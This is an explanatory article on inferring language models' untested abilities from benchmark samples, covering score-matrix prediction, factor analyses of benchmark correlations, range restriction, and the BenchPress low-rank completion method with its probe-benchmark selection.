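# Predicting a language model's untested abilities from its performance on a sample of tasks

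## What the inference claims and what it needs

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text how to continue or answer the text a user gives it. The same model can translate a contract, prove a theorem, repair software or play a text adventure, so nobody can list everything it might do, let alone test it all. Evaluators therefore test a model on some tasks and infer how it would do on the rest. Some use an explicit formula to predict a score from known ones. Many more people make this kind of inference without noticing, when they read that a model did well on a mathematics test and conclude that it is good at mathematics.

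Evaluators usually test many models on the same benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of the benchmarks that *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) examines, has 89 items, each a job for a model to do in a computer terminal. Every system gets five attempts at each item, and its score on the item is the share of attempts that succeed.

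The inference uses a model's scores on tested tasks to estimate its score on an untested one. A claim about an ability, such as skill at coding, is shorthand for many such estimates. It is true to the extent that the model would score well on coding tasks in general.

### Why not run everything

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) counted 40 language benchmarks in the release of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and 43 in that of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Those published scores are a small part of the testing. Developers run the same benchmarks repeatedly during training to compare versions and choose which to release, and customers run more afterwards for their own purposes. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that these evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days.

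Testing is especially expensive for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a terminal, because every step uses computation. One pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, costs several hundred dollars according to *EarlyEval* (2026), which draws on a public leaderboard of measured costs. A pass over the related SWE-bench Multimodal cost more than $1,000 for two of three leading models and more than $2,200 for the most expensive. On another leaderboard, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* found that running one agent on eight benchmarks cost a median of roughly $800. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average price of a SWE-bench Verified run has stayed roughly constant over time, with some models now costing thousands of dollars. These sums are small for a company that trains frontier models, but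 they are a burden for a university group that wants to compare twenty models and for anyone who has to repeat the test after each change to an agent.

Some abilities would be hard to test directly even if money were no obstacle. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the example of AI research. The most important work happens inside companies, where outsiders cannot see it, and a realistic test would tie up a lot of computing hardware. Whole jobs are also hard to test, since most benchmarks consist of narrow, well-specified tasks. One project has let an AI agent own and run a real café, but this is closer to a case study than a benchmark. And if a model can improve at a task through repeated attempts after its release, tests before release cannot establish the limit of what it will be able to do. In all these cases, evaluators have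 to infer untested abilities from what they can measure.

### Score matrices and hidden scores

An explicit prediction usually starts with a score matrix, a table with models as rows, benchmarks as columns and scores in the cells. Most cells are empty because nobody ran the model on that benchmark or published the result. In the matrix that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled from public sources, 23.3% of the cells have scores. The prediction estimates the score missing from an empty cell using the scores in other cells.

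To measure how accurate such predictions are, researchers hide some known scores, called held-out scores, predict them from the rest, and compare the predictions with the actual scores. The result depends heavily on which scores they hide.

In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) tested such predictions on 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a large set of tasks contributed by researchers. Each result recorded the model's family, its size, the task, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and a score between 0 and 1. Their predictor estimated the score from the other details. In the easiest trial, they hid results at random, so the predictor might have to estimate a model's score with two worked examples from its scores with one and with three. In the hardest, they set aside some model families and some tasks and hid every score those families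 got on those tasks. A developer faces a similar problem after testing a new model family on part of BIG-bench and wanting to predict its scores on the rest.

They measured success by R², which is one minus the ratio of the total squared prediction error to the total squared distance of the true scores from their average. An R² of 1 is perfect, and an R² of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. R² fell from above 0.95 in the easiest trial to 0.86 in the hardest, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows what was held out.

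Even the hardest of these trials was fairly easy, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, because each model family and each task appeared somewhere in the data used to fit the predictor, though never together. Statisticians call this kind of prediction interpolation. Extrapolation is prediction for a model or task outside the range of those used to fit the predictor, such as a model larger than any in the table.

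A related term, out-of-distribution, describes a model or task that differs in kind from the data used to fit either the predictor or the language model. The term causes confusion when writers don't say which of the two they mean. A benchmark that is missing from every score matrix is new to the predictor, but it may still resemble thousands of exercises in the language model's training data.

The score in the cell also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort that evaluators use to get the model's best performance, and on the harness, the software around the model during the test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that chance in how a model generates text can move a score by 1 to 3 points between identical runs, and that changing the harness can move it by more than 5. A prediction may therefore miss by 3 points only because of this variation. Low scores need particular care,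 because a model that fails may lack the ability or the evaluators may not have found how to elicit it. Epoch AI observes that nobody yet knows the best way to use extra computation on a hard task; candidates include longer reasoning, several agents at once and specialised harnesses.

### An invented example

The following scores are invented. Four models, A to D, have taken a mathematics benchmark, a coding benchmark and a newly designed game, each marked out of 100. A fifth model, E, has taken only the mathematics benchmark.

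| Model | Mathematics | Coding | New game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 25 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 45 | 1 |
| C | 60 | 65 | 1 |
| D | 80 | 85 | 0 |
| E | 70 | ? | ? |

Each tested model's coding score is its mathematics score plus 5, so the four pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. The correlation across models is the degree to which models that score high on one benchmark also score high on the other, and here it takes its maximum value of 1. For E, the line predicts a coding score of 70 + 5 = 75. Real scores scatter around such a line, though many pairs of benchmarks correlate strongly.

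Extrapolating the line fails even in this simple example. A model with 97 in mathematics would get 102 in coding, which is impossible. The relation has to bend somewhere near the top, but these four models do not show where.

The game scores show no trend to fit. The best straight line through the four scores is flat at half a point, so it predicts half a point for E and every other model, whatever their mathematics scores. This only repeats that A to D failed and is hardly a forecast that E will fail. If E is the first model to have whatever the game requires, it might score 40, and nobody could have predicted that from the table. Prediction from a score matrix needs earlier models whose scores differ on the task in question, which is not the case when every model so far has failed it.

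### Correlation across models and carry-over within one

People often confuse two claims about such a table. The first is that scores correlate across models, so models that are better at mathematics tend to be better at coding. The second is that skill carries over within one model, so if its developers make it better at mathematics and do nothing else, it also gets better at coding.

The invented models show how scores can correlate without carry-over. Suppose each developer buys matching amounts of training exercises in mathematics and coding, D's developer buys far more of both than A's, and exercises in one subject teach nothing about the other. The first two columns would be exactly as above, with a correlation of 1. If B's developer then trained it further on mathematics alone until its mathematics score reached 60, the fitted line would give 65 for coding, but B would stay at 45.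 With full carry-over, B would have reached 65. The original table is the same in both cases, so no analysis of it could distinguish them.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes the same ambiguity in terms of a "deep" and a "contingent" world. In the deep world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate and each has to be developed separately, but scores rise together because customers want models that do many things and developers work on all of them. The history of AI has examples of both patterns. AlphaGo, the program that surpassed human players at the board game Go, could do nothing else, while early large language models overtook specialised systems on many language tasks after training on general web text. In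 August 2026 Epoch AI still listed the reason for the correlations among its open questions. It may well be that improvement carries over among some tasks and not others.

Differences in release date also cause correlation between tasks. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. A table that spans several years will therefore show high correlations even between tasks with little in common.

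Psychologists have long faced this problem with people. Scores on different intelligence tests correlate positively, and one general factor, a single number per person, accounts for much of the difference between people on all of them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) warns against concluding that the brain has one general intelligence module. The correlations could also arise because any two tests draw on some of the same basic processes, or because separate abilities help one another grow, as language helps reasoning. In the paper's model of this last idea, each ability has its own upper limit, unrelated to the limits of the others, and its growth also feeds the growth of the rest. If all the mutual influences are equally strong, this model implies exactly the same pattern of correlations as a model with one general factor.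 A general factor may therefore be a cause of the scores, as temperature causes the readings on a set of thermometers, or only a summary of them, as an economic index summarises many companies' fortunes.

A correlation across people can even reverse within one person. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* (von Oertzen, Schmiedek and Voelkle, 2020) gives the example of typing. Fast typists are generally also more accurate, yet a typist who hurries makes more mistakes because she has less attention to give to accuracy. Something similar could happen to a language model if its developers shifted training from one skill to another within a fixed budget. Whether it does has to be tested by experiment, since the typing example shows only that comparing many individuals cannot rule it out.

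A prediction's target determines which of the two claims it needs. Correlation is enough to predict E's coding score if E's developer prepared it much as the other developers prepared their models. If E's developer trained it only for mathematics, the 75 is useless unless skill carries over from mathematics to coding. Predictions about a task that no developer trained for can rely only on carry-over.

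*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) recommends a check before transferring an estimate between two benchmarks that were not built to measure the same thing. The check is to estimate each model's ability from each benchmark separately and see whether the two sets of estimates agree across models. This is sensible advice, but the check tests only for correlation, so A and D would pass it whether or not mathematics had ever helped them to code.

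A direct test of carry-over would use tasks unlike anything in training. Epoch AI suggests testing whether scores on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark follow general capability. A benchmark is uncontaminated if the models' training data contains neither its items nor near copies of them. However, outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual.

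### How far the inference has to reach

The distance between the tasks that evaluators ran and the task they care about varies a great deal. Roughly from near to far, the inference may have to reach:

1. Other items of the same benchmark. An evaluator runs a hundred questions out of several thousand and estimates the full score. The same people wrote all the questions, in the same format and under the same scoring rule.
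2. Other benchmarks, as with E's coding score. Subject, format and scoring may all change, while the models in the table stay comparable to the new one.
3. Stronger models. The tasks may be familiar, but the new model is better than every model used to fit the predictor, and a relation that held among weaker models may bend or break.
4. Other kinds of task, for instance from questions with short answers to work that takes an agent many steps, where one early mistake can spoil the rest.
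5. Tasks that training did not cover. These are out-of-distribution for the language model itself, so good preparation cannot explain a good score.
6. Use in practice. Real users bring vague requests and unfinished materials, and often there is no scoring rule. Benchmarks measure performance on tasks, so to stand in for practice their tasks would have to mirror the ones people care about, as *recent progress on the science of evaluations* argues. Ye and colleagues concede that BIG-bench, whose tasks came from researchers, may not do so.

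The order is rough, and the distances add up. A company that uses a new model's published benchmark results to judge whether it could take over customer support has to extrapolate across several of them at once, because the model may be stronger than any before it, the work takes many steps, and customers' questions will differ from the benchmark's.

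## How strongly benchmark scores correlate across models

Sparse testing means running a few tasks and inferring performance on the rest. It works only to the extent that task scores correlate across models. Several groups have measured these correlations and found that nearly all are positive.

Most of the groups used factor analysis, a method that psychologists developed for human intelligence tests. They used it to look for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would reproduce the observed correlations. With a single factor, each model gets one number and each benchmark gets a loading, which is its correlation with that number. The square of the loading is the share of the benchmark's variance (the average squared distance of its scores from their mean) that the factor accounts for. If a benchmark's loading is 0.9, the factor accounts for 81% of its variance. Two benchmarks with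 loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the observed correlations differ from these products by more than chance would explain, one factor is not enough.

### One factor, three or eight

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models, GPT-3 and its contemporaries, on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language tests. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.56, but individual correlations varied widely. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, correlated at 0.96 with a test of social bias and at −0.05 with a test of grammar. Three factors fitted the scores best, which the team named comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning. They accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance respectively, and 82% together.

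Burnell and colleagues report that the three factors reproduced the correlations rather poorly, which they expected with so few models, though a second statistical method grouped the tasks in much the same way. The reasoning factor also calls for caution because it largely reflects how two models differed from the rest. Two large versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11 on this factor, while the next model scored 1.04 and 23 of the 29 scored below zero. A sample without those two models might have produced different results.

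Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample of 591 models, which remained after they removed near-copies from 3,862 models in a public repository. They compared these models on 12 tests. Correlations between the tests ranged from 0.35 to 0.99, with a mean of 0.73. The structure that fitted the data had a general factor behind all 12 tests, a weaker factor for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between pairs of tests. Neither the four separate abilities they had expected nor a single factor alone fitted. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance (the average of the twelve squared loadings), compared with usually 40 to 50% in people.

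Part of the difference between models and people comes from the tests. Ilić and Gignac point out that a model can answer thousands of questions without tiring, so its scores contain less of the noise that weakens correlations. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the mean correlation was 0.63. They also concede that their tests covered a narrow range. Nine of the 12 came from one benchmark, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school, university and professional subjects. The three MMLU composites of general and professional knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two short sets of elementary mathematics questions, also from MMLU. The average model got 33% of one set and 31% of the other right, when guessing would give 25%. Scores this close to guessing contain little information about ability, so even two tests of the same subject can correlate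 weakly.

A more recent paper, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), also found one factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes the results. The factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark's loading on it was above 0.76, so even the most weakly related benchmark shared about 58% of its variance with the factor.

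Haznitrama and colleagues concluded that many benchmarks measure the same thing, and they adapted three tests from human neuropsychology to measure something else. Across ten models, the combined score on these tests still correlated at 0.86 with the average of standard benchmarks. But one of the tests, an image version of the pattern-completion puzzles called Raven's matrices, correlated with that average at just 0.09. With ten models, the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this result is only a hint that some abilities are separate from the general factor.

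Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. Their tasks were more varied, including dialogue, summarising and ethical judgement, but the number of factors also depended on their rule for counting them. They kept factors that explained more variance than one average task, and aimed to explain 85% of the total. Haznitrama and colleagues used a stricter check, parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than those that appear in random data. Maimon and colleagues do not claim that eight is the correct number. An evaluator can predict a score without settling the number of factors, because the size of the correlations limits how accurate the prediction can be.

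### How much a few benchmarks can predict

Epoch AI measured how strongly models' scores correlate between benchmarks, using every pair from a set of 15 that had at least five models in common. It used rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same domain, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for two in different domains. A correlation based on only five models is imprecise, though the median over many pairs is more reliable. The similarity in rankings motivated the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the index's method, which puts models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties on one scale.

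A correlation of 0.68 may sound high, but its value for prediction takes a calculation. Suppose that every pair of benchmarks has the same ordinary correlation r, and use Epoch's median as a rough value for it. Rescale the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An evaluator runs k benchmarks on a new model and uses their average to predict its score on another. Across models, the average of the k scores has a variance of (1 + (k − 1)·r)/k, and its covariance with the other benchmark is r. Squaring the covariance and dividing by the variance gives the share of the other benchmark's variance that the prediction accounts for:

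share predicted = k·r² / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

The table gives the results for r = 0.68. The last column converts them to points on a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Benchmarks run | Share of variance predicted | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.0 points |
| 1 | 46% | 14.7 points |
| 5 | 62% | 12.3 points |
| 10 | 65% | 11.8 points |
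| No limit | 68% | 11.3 points |

The first benchmark provides most of the reduction in prediction error. Going from one to five removes another 2.4 points, and an unlimited number would remove only one more. As the number of benchmarks k grows, their average becomes a nearly perfect measure of what all the benchmarks have in common, and the predicted share approaches r.

The remaining 32% is specific to the benchmark the evaluator did not run. It includes any skill the other benchmarks don't require, how much each developer trained its model for this kind of task, the effects of format and harness, and chance variation in the scores. The evaluator could reduce this share by running a few items from the missing benchmark, but not by running more of the other benchmarks.

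Some real benchmarks correlate more strongly than others, so the choice of probe set matters. Suppose an evaluator uses five coding benchmarks to predict a mathematics score, and the coding benchmarks correlate at 0.79 with one another and at 0.68 with mathematics. Together they predict 56% of the variance in mathematics scores across models, and adding more such coding benchmarks could not raise this above 59%. Five benchmarks from different domains predict better because they provide less redundant information. Using more than one number per model, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos do with two, can also improve predictions.

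### Strong and weak models in one table

Some of Epoch AI's correlations are high partly because, as noted earlier, the models came out years apart. A buyer choosing between this month's leading models is comparing a much narrower range of ability.

A standard formula shows the effect. Let r be the correlation in the wide group, and let u be the standard deviation of the first benchmark's scores in the narrow group divided by that in the wide group. If the same straight line fits both groups, with the same scatter around it, the correlation in the narrow group is

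r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²·u²)

With r = 0.90 and u = 0.3, this gives 0.27/√0.2629, or about 0.53. Suppose that scores on both benchmarks have a standard deviation of 20 points in the wide group. The regression line then has a slope of 0.9, and scores scatter around it with a standard deviation of 8.7 points. In the narrow group, the first benchmark's standard deviation is only 6 points, so differences on it account for a standard deviation of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 points on the second, which is less than the scatter of 8.7 points that remains.

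The prediction is off by as many points as before, so it works just as well for an evaluator who needs only a rough score. But it is much less useful for deciding which of two leading models is better, because the errors are now larger than most of the differences that the line predicts between such models.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured how much of the general factor comes from steady improvement over time. He used 19 models' scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. In place of a factor he used the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, and it accounted for 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The first component of these distances still accounted for 77% of their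 variance, and the correlations between benchmarks still averaged 0.71. Improvement over time therefore accounts for only part of the general factor. Models that are good for their release date on one benchmark tend to be good for their date on the others, though this may partly reflect size, which can differ greatly among models released at the same time.

The rise and fall in Krakauer's title is a separate claim with much weaker support. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance on the five benchmarks among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those released from April to September 2024. For later models, he reports 64% on four benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.43. He attributes the fall to specialisation, as companies began to build models that reason at length, use tools or concentrate on code.

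The first two of these figures are based on seven models each, and the last on four. Krakauer also compared his data with versions in which he had shuffled every column, and no second factor was distinguishable from chance in any group large enough to test. Range restriction could also explain some of the fall, because average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the first two periods, leaving the models less room to differ as scores neared the maximum. Specialisation may be real, but there are too few models here, and the benchmarks are too dated, to establish it.

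*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared the scores of 34 more recent models on SWE-bench Verified and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Ten companies released the models between June 2024 and March 2026, and most of the scores came from the companies themselves. The correlation was 0.72, or 0.65 among the 23 models with the best-documented scores. Predictions of the GPQA Diamond score from the SWE-bench Verified score had a 95% margin of 16.2 points either way. For a model that scores 80 on SWE-bench Verified, the fitted line predicts 87 on GPQA Diamond, with a range of 71 to 104, although the maximum score is 100. Amin reports that five models released after he fixed the line fell within the margin, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the margin is so wide.

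Even this sample is wide for a study of frontier models, with coding scores from about 17 to 81. Their standard deviation, calculated from Amin's figures, is about 17 points. If a group of models had a standard deviation of only 5 points, the correlation would be about 0.3 by the range-restriction formula. The five best coding models in his data are within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, but their science scores span 9.1 points. Among those five, the coding score is almost no help in predicting which model is best at science.

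### Why the scores rise together

One possible explanation for the general factor is that larger models trained on more and better text improve at most tasks. Burnell and colleagues found that model size, on a logarithmic scale, correlated at 0.70 with comprehension, 0.51 with reasoning and 0.49 with language modelling. Ilić and Gignac's general factor correlated with size at 0.54, which corresponds to 29% of the variance. However, size is a crude measure of scale because it leaves out the amount and quality of the training text.

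The general factor could also come from shared training targets, as in Epoch AI's contingent world, where developers work on many separate abilities at once. Krakauer notes that developers try to do well on known benchmarks, which creates a feedback loop that human intelligence testing does not have. On this account, the general factor partly measures how well models were prepared for the tasks, and a skill that nobody trains for could lag far behind.

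A third possibility is that the tests are too similar. Ilić and Gignac's heavy use of MMLU must have raised their correlations somewhat, and Haznitrama and colleagues interpret the single factor they found as a sign that the benchmarks are redundant. Burnell and colleagues, whose tasks ranged from mathematics to predicting the next word of a tweet, found a lower average correlation. But they also tested far fewer models, and older ones, so the comparison is only suggestive.

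These explanations are compatible, and each is probably partly true. Scale alone does not easily explain one of Burnell and colleagues' results. Instruction tuning, which is further training to follow users' requests, correlated at 0.44 with reasoning and at −0.50 with language modelling. The negative correlation is over 29 models, and two small InstructGPT models with very poor language modelling contribute heavily to it. Still, the result suggests that a choice in training can raise one ability and lower another.

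The explanations make different predictions about unfamiliar tasks. If scale improves a model broadly, its score on the general factor should help predict its performance even on those tasks. If the correlation comes from shared training targets, it should weaken on tasks outside that training. If it comes from similarity between the tests, it should weaken as soon as the format or the required skill changes.

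### What the general factor leaves over

The general factor does not capture all the systematic differences between models. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Greg Burnham examined the scores behind the Capabilities Index, which then combined 39 benchmarks. After removing the dominant dimension, he found a second one and called it "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. A personal blog's notes on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describe Claudiness as being good at code and bad at everything else.

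Amin's data show a similar tilt. Anthropic's models scored on average 6.9 points lower in science than their coding scores predicted, and Google's scored 5.5 points higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 13.1 points below its predicted science score, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 3 points above its own, so the tilt depends on the release as much as on the company. It can also change without retraining. When GPT-5.4 used more computation per answer, its science score rose 7.8 points relative to the score predicted from coding.

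After removing the first component from his five benchmarks, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He took this as evidence that gains in one ability come at the expense of another.

Most of that negative average correlation follows from the arithmetic. His first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's own average from its five scores. The remainders then sum to about zero for every model, so a model that is above its average on some benchmarks must be below it on others. When five remainders sum to zero and have equal variance, their average correlation is exactly −1/4, whether or not any ability harms another. For the same reason, any second component must have positive weights on some benchmarks and negative weights on others. "Bad at everything else" can therefore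 mean only that a model does worse on the other benchmarks than expected from its overall level.

The tilt affects predictions whatever its cause. An evaluator whose probe set contained only coding benchmarks would overestimate a code-heavy model's science score, and adding more coding benchmarks would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong number. Including one science benchmark in the probe set would reveal the error.

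## Recovering a full scorecard from five benchmarks

BenchPress is a program that estimates the missing scores in a score matrix. Zeng and Papailiopoulos, of Microsoft Research, built it for people who can run only a few benchmarks on a model and want to know roughly how the model would do on the rest. BenchPress covers 133 benchmarks, about three times as many as the largest factor study described above.

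### A table of published scores

To build the table, Zeng and Papailiopoulos copied every score from the release documents of a few recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Such documents usually also include competitors' scores, so each one led to more models and documents. Public leaderboards filled some of the remaining gaps. In May 2026 the raw table had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with scores in only 7.6% of its cells.

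They kept one setting per model and one version per benchmark so that a predictor couldn't copy a score from a near-duplicate. They also dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than 8. The final table covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Its 2,604 scores, an average of 31 per model, fill 23.3% of the cells.

About four in five of these scores come from developers' own materials, although according to another passage in the paper, roughly half come from outside the model's own developer. When sources disagreed, the developer's release post took priority over an independent leaderboard. BenchPress therefore estimates the score a developer would be likely to publish. An independent test with other prompts or another harness could give a different result even if the prediction were perfect.

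Developers also choose which results to publish. If they tend to leave out disappointing ones, the true scores in the empty cells will be lower than the predictions. Hiding published scores and predicting them cannot reveal this gap.

### How BenchPress fills a cell

BenchPress first replaces each percentage score s with its logit, ln(s/(100 − s)), which turns 50 into 0, 90 into 2.2 and 99 into 4.6. On this scale the step from 90 to 99 is slightly larger than the step from 50 to 90, which is reasonable because a model that improves from 90 to 99 makes only a tenth as many mistakes. BenchPress leaves scores that are not percentages, such as programming contest ratings, unchanged.

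Next, BenchPress standardises each benchmark by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A value of 1 means one standard deviation above the average of the models that took that benchmark, whether the benchmark is easy or hard.

The prediction for model m on benchmark b is then

x̂(m,b) = x̄ + (x̄ₘ − x̄) + (x̄_b − x̄) + u₁(m)·v₁(b) + u₂(m)·v₂(b)

x̄ is the average of all known values, x̄ₘ is the model's average and x̄_b is the benchmark's. The prediction is the sum of an overall level, an offset for the model, an offset for the benchmark and a correction. The correction uses two numbers for each model, u₁ and u₂, and two for each benchmark, v₁ and v₂. If u₁ measured a model's relative strength in coding, v₁ would measure how much that strength raises the model's score on the benchmark.

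Standardising sets every benchmark's average to zero, so x̄ and x̄_b are also zero. This leaves only the model's own average plus the correction.

To find the u's and v's, BenchPress minimises the sum of squared errors over the known cells plus a penalty:

Σ (x − x̂)² + λ·(Σu² + Σv²), with λ = 0.1

The penalty keeps the corrections small for models and benchmarks with few scores, where large corrections would mostly fit noise. Solving for all the numbers at once is difficult, but if the v's are fixed, finding the best u's is an ordinary regression problem with an exact solution, and so is finding the best v's when the u's are fixed. Alternating least squares switches between the two until the numbers stop changing much. BenchPress does this from ten random starting points and averages the results.

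Finally, BenchPress reverses the standardising and the logit to get a score. Suppose a benchmark's logits have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the model's average is 0.8 and the correction is 0.1. The predicted logit is 0.5 + 1 × (0.8 + 0.1) = 1.4, which corresponds to a score of 100/(1 + e^−1.4), or about 80. If the model's average were 1.8, the predicted score would be about 92. The result never passes 100, however strong the model is, so BenchPress avoids the impossible score of 102 that the straight line gave in the invented example.

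### Whether two numbers are enough

Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe their table as approximately rank 2, meaning that two numbers per model and two per benchmark reproduce most of it. BenchPress uses three per model because it adds the model's average to the two corrections. To test different ranks, they hid some scores and filled them in with Soft-Impute, a simpler method that approximates a table at a chosen rank. The error was lowest at rank 2.

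They repeated the trial with the newest 17 models, predicting each from the older models and two thirds of its own scores. Rank 2 was again best on the logit scale, while the first three ranks did about equally well on raw scores. Describing each model with two numbers is therefore a sensible choice for this table. Models may still have more than two abilities, because a table with so many gaps contains too little information to estimate many numbers per model, and noise could hide a third real factor.

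The other evidence comes from blocks of the table with no missing scores. For each block, Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculated the share of the variance that the largest components account for. The last column below, added here, gives the smallest share that the two largest components could account for in any table of that size.

| Benchmarks | Models | One component | Two components | Minimum for two |
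|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% | 50% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% | 29% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% | 33% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% | 40% |

Once the benchmark means are subtracted, the scores of six models can vary in at most five independent directions, so the two largest must cover at least two fifths of the variance. Random scores would exceed that minimum, since some directions always come out larger than others. The blocks are good evidence for one dominant factor, but even the largest block covers only 13 of the 133 benchmarks, so they provide little evidence of how many more factors the rest of the table needs.

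The dominant factor is again the general factor. All 133 benchmarks load on it in the same direction, and its ranking of the models is close to the ranking by plain average score (a rank correlation of 0.89). The second factor has coding and long documents at one end, and competition mathematics and web research at the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rank above the much stronger GPT-5.5 on it, which resembles Epoch AI's "Claudiness". Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that this factor may be related to task preparation, meaning how much a model was trained on the kind of task in a benchmark.

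### The errors on hidden scores

In the main trial, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from all the remaining scores. The median absolute error was 4.63 points.

Much of the accuracy comes from knowing the benchmark's average score. Predicting the benchmark's average logit for every model gave a median error of 10.04 points, and BenchPress's median error is a little less than half that. A baseline that also adjusts for each model's overall strength, but uses untransformed scores, had a median error of 8.19 points.

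The choice of algorithm matters less. Simple regressions on the most strongly correlated benchmarks had median errors of 4.64 to 4.67 points, about the same as BenchPress, but couldn't predict about one cell in six because of missing data. GPT-5.5 had a median error of 4.70 when it was given a model's known scores and the scores of five similar models, without names. With the real names, its error fell to 3.50, possibly because its training data included information about the models' strengths or some of the published scores.

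BenchPress's gain over a simple baseline varies from table to table. On a table built from the HELM leaderboard, its median error was 2.87 points, against 4.12 for predicting each benchmark's median. On one built from Every Eval Ever, a shared repository of results, its median error was 2.89 points, against 7.00 for the baseline. BenchPress's error was almost the same on both tables, but it was 30% lower than the baseline's on the first and 59% lower on the second.

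Zeng and Papailiopoulos updated their own table on 26 August 2026. After the same filtering it has 129 models, 253 benchmarks and 4,905 scores, with 15.0% of its cells filled. The median error on it is 4.43 points, the lowest of the 329 configurations they compared. The method still worked on the larger table, although most of the old scores presumably remain in it.

### The large misses

The median error can be low even when many predictions are far off. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also calculated ranges meant to contain the true score 90% of the time, which were typically 27 points wide. A prediction of 70 would come with a range of about 56 to 84, which on most benchmarks covers the scores of both mediocre and very good models.

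Typical error is about forty times larger for the hardest models to predict than for the easiest. Models that do not reason at length before answering are harder to predict than those that do, and weak models are harder to predict than strong ones. Of 49 benchmarks examined individually, 14 had a median error of more than 15% of the true score.

To find the benchmarks that correlate closely with the fewest others, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted each benchmark from the one most correlated with it. The weakest of these correlations was 0.62, for a suite of safety tests, followed by 0.68 for MRCR v1, a test of retrieval from long conversations. HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, correlated most strongly with a long-document test, at −0.79. Among these hard cases, ComplexFuncBench, a test of calling software functions, had the largest typical error, at 11.4 points.

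At the other end, 127 of 132 benchmarks had a partner with a correlation of at least 0.85 in absolute value, and the median was 0.97. Luck can produce some of these high correlations because some pairs have only five models in common. Two unrelated benchmarks with five common models have about a 7% chance of reaching 0.85, so a benchmark with dozens of possible partners will often reach it with at least one. Zeng and Papailiopoulos themselves dismiss the 0.99 correlation between GDPval, which covers professional work, and a web-search benchmark, because it comes from five frontier models that differ mainly in overall strength.

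### Choosing five probes

The probe set is the few benchmarks that an evaluator actually runs. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose theirs greedily: they took the single benchmark that reduced the error most, then the one that helped most in combination with it, and so on. The first five were:

- GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions;
- Humanity's Last Exam, very hard questions from many academic fields;
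- the Codeforces rating for competitive programming;
- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU;
- ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract grid puzzles.

With these five, the median error was 3.93 points. When limited to benchmarks that are cheap to run, the greedy method selected GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, a code-editing test called Aider Polyglot, and two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME 2026. The error was then 4.55 points. Trying all 53,130 possible sets of five cheap benchmarks lowered it only to 4.47, so the greedy method did almost as well as an exhaustive search.

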